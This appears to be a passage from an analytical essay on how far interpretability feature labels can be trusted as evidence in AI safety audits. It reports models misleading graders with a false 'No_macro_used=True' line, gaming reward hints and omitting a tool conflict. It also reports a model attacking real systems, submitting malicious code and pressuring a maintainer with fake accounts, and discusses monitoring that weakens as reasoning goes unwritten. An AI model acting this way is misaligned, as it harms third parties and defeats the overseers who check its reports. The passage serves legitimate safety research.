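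Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the automatic grader agreed with them on 97%. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. The automatic grader flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, so its false alarm rate per description on ordinary coding work must be much lower than 3%. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, in which the grader mistook a topic for a belief, the same error that breaks premise 3.

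No one can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by changing things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's evaluation awareness, and rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. Each time, the measure moved in the predicted direction, even in transcripts where the model barely mentioned a test. The realistic rewrites are probably the most convincing evidence, since the comparison between tests and real use involves so many other differences.

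These checks support comparisons, such as the claim that one set of tests looks more artificial to the model than another. They don't provide a miss rate. Even if no descriptions in a transcript are flagged, the model could have recognised the test on a token that wasn't sampled, or in a way the verbalizer didn't describe.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for the causes of odd behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. In one transcript, a mention of vodka seemed a possible cue, but references to Russian appeared before the word, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

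In five transcripts, each with a different language, the researchers counted how often the descriptions mentioned the language the model was about to switch to. The descriptions mentioned it well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

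The verbalizer's descriptions had named the idea, and the researchers confirmed from the training data that there was a cause of the suspected kind. Readers can accept this finding without trusting the descriptions, because if the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would have found nothing in the data.

The second case is less clear. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account. In the graphs, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned anything and outweighed one for numbers ending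 in 92.

Some of the descriptions also referred to deception, but only on the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That may be right, but they treat the absence of the word "deception" from the earlier descriptions as evidence that no plan existed, without a measure of how often the descriptions miss plans of this kind. The attribution graphs explain where 491 came from but not why the model didn't mention 492.

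A reader who already suspected the model of dishonesty could have taken the same descriptions as proof of it, which is another reason to use blinded readers.

The descriptions in Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, were even more suggestive. The model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader.

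Anyone can see from the script that the line is false, but the motive that the descriptions add is harder to check. To study similar behaviour in Opus 4.6, the researchers asked it for a random odd number, with or without a hint in the instructions that it would be rewarded for even ones. Without the hint, the model always gave an odd number. With the hint, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed the reward to a penalty in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

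This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something about reward that affected the model's choice. It only indirectly supports the interpretation of the macro case, which involved a different model and a more complicated motive.

### Internal evidence in the 2026 incidents

The question of what a model believed became more pressing in 2026, after Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. According to noze's commentary on the assessment, *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the evidence came from rerunning parts of the transcripts, questioning the models outside their original context, and analysing activations. For an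 outside check, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much a finding of no incidents depends on what was searched. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage, which took little compute, looked for signs such as web addresses and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to read. The search found no further case as serious. The signs were used only to choose which transcripts to read, so they didn't have to prove that an incident had occurred.

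A separate incident occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

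AISI investigated independently of Anthropic, using a method that didn't require naming features. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation, watched the model and asked it about the limits of the task. The model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

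Suppose a feature labelled "this is a simulation" had been active throughout such an attack. Even if the label were accurate, someone defending the model could still be wrong to conclude that it sincerely believed nobody would get hurt. A model can represent the idea of a simulation because it is generating an excuse, or because the instructions mentioned one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. It seems right to do the same when a simulation feature is active.

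### Labels as detectors of harmful text

A label's practical value is easier to measure on tasks where people can agree on the right answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons chosen for their apparent meaning could detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their top-activating passages, their automatic descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the model's output, without any labelled examples of harmful text.

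The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or for passages with a similar meaning, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the names and readouts carried information beyond the words in the text. A company that already has good examples of the harm it fears should still probably train a classifier. A neuron chosen by description is more useful for a new kind of harm that has no examples yet. The results can't be attributed to the automatic descriptions alone, because the selection also used the passages and the output readouts.

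The same neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in models by further training. In a similar test, automated auditors traced a planted fault to its cause more often when they had descriptions from natural language autoencoders. Planted faults are useful because researchers know the right answer. But the auditor may also know that there is a fault to find, and a real audit needs to report no fault when there is none.

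Success in labeling features for harmful text doesn't show that labels for deception are right. A rater can tell from the text alone that instructions for making a bomb are harmful, but not whether "I have checked the file" is true. Testing a deception label therefore requires pairs of transcripts in which the model writes much the same thing but the record shows that only one statement is true. If the feature is active on 20 of 25 lies and 1 of 25 matching true statements, it is tracking something close to deception. If it is active on all 50, it is probably responding to the subject matter.

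Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide knowledge about cyberattacks rather than remove it. A model can therefore do badly on questions about cyberattacks while still containing the answers. Inferring honesty from an inactive deception feature is risky for the same reason, because the model could be deceptive without activating that feature.

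### Hypotheses, tasks and monitoring

Researchers disagree about how far a safety argument can rely on labels. Sharkey and colleagues take the most cautious position, that a label remains a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend treating their descriptions as a convenient source of ideas to confirm by other, often more resource-intensive, methods. The faulty training data is a good example of this approach working. Its weakness is that it includes no rule for when to stop testing, which a company with a release date needs.

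Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability by measurable success on concrete tasks, chosen because progress on them would bring a real safety goal closer. They give the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) adds that simple steering worked better in that case than more complex methods. On this view, a label deserves some trust if it helps people do something they couldn't do before, even if it is an imperfect description.

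They argue partly from their own experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reproduce a model's activations with few active features, and learned less from this than from trying to put SAEs to use. For instance, they expected a classifier built from a few readable SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly didn't. This matters for safety arguments because people may be tempted to assume that a detector with a readable label will work in situations where nobody has tested it.

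Some readers thought the proposal gave up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance what their work would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. For labels, the choice of tasks is a more serious worry. Success at spotting harmful text shows only that a label works for harmful text, and no good task exists yet for the cases that frighten people most.

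Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, but now prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

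At present, an auditor who sees a "deception" feature become active can look for support in the model's written reasoning. If models write less of their reasoning down, this check will become weaker while people depend more on internal evidence such as the label. The best checks in Anthropic's own cases came from other sources, including training data, edited prompts and comparisons with random vectors, which will still be available.

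Lindsey and the Google DeepMind group both want evidence that a method works in practice, and neither needs a label to be more than a hypothesis at the start. They disagree about what counts as enough evidence, which should depend on how the label is used. A label used to choose which transcripts a person reads needs to beat random selection. If researchers treat a feature's failure to activate as evidence of honesty, they need to measure how often it misses dishonesty in cases like the ones in question.

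### What to record when a label is evidence

Someone who cites a label in a safety argument should give readers enough information to estimate that miss rate and judge whether it applies. The right-hand column below shows an invented record for a "deception" feature.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Who found and named the feature, and what they were looking for | A researcher searching for deception picked the feature, and a language model wrote the label |
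| Examples shown | How many, from which text, and from which part of the activation range | The 20 top-activating passages, from English novels and news |
| Agreement | How many people judged independently, on what task, and with what result | Three people who didn't know about the search predicted responses to 40 new passages (Fleiss' kappa 0.60) |
| Tests | The threshold, the misses and the false alarms, and whether anyone changed the label afterwards | Missed 3 of 40 known lies, active in 10 of 200 honest transcripts, label unchanged |
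| Languages covered | The languages of the examples and, separately, of the tests | English only, for both |

The record should also name the model version, because further training can change what a feature responds to. If the labeller seriously considered other names, listing them would help readers choose which near misses to test.

In the invented record, the feature missed three of 40 known lies, a rate of 7.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 20%. If 5% of transcripts are deceptive and the feature doesn't activate on an English transcript, the chance that the transcript is deceptive is between about 0.1% and 1.1%, provided the 40 known lies resemble the lies the model might tell. The record has no miss rate for Serbian transcripts, so for those the reader should keep the estimate at 5%.
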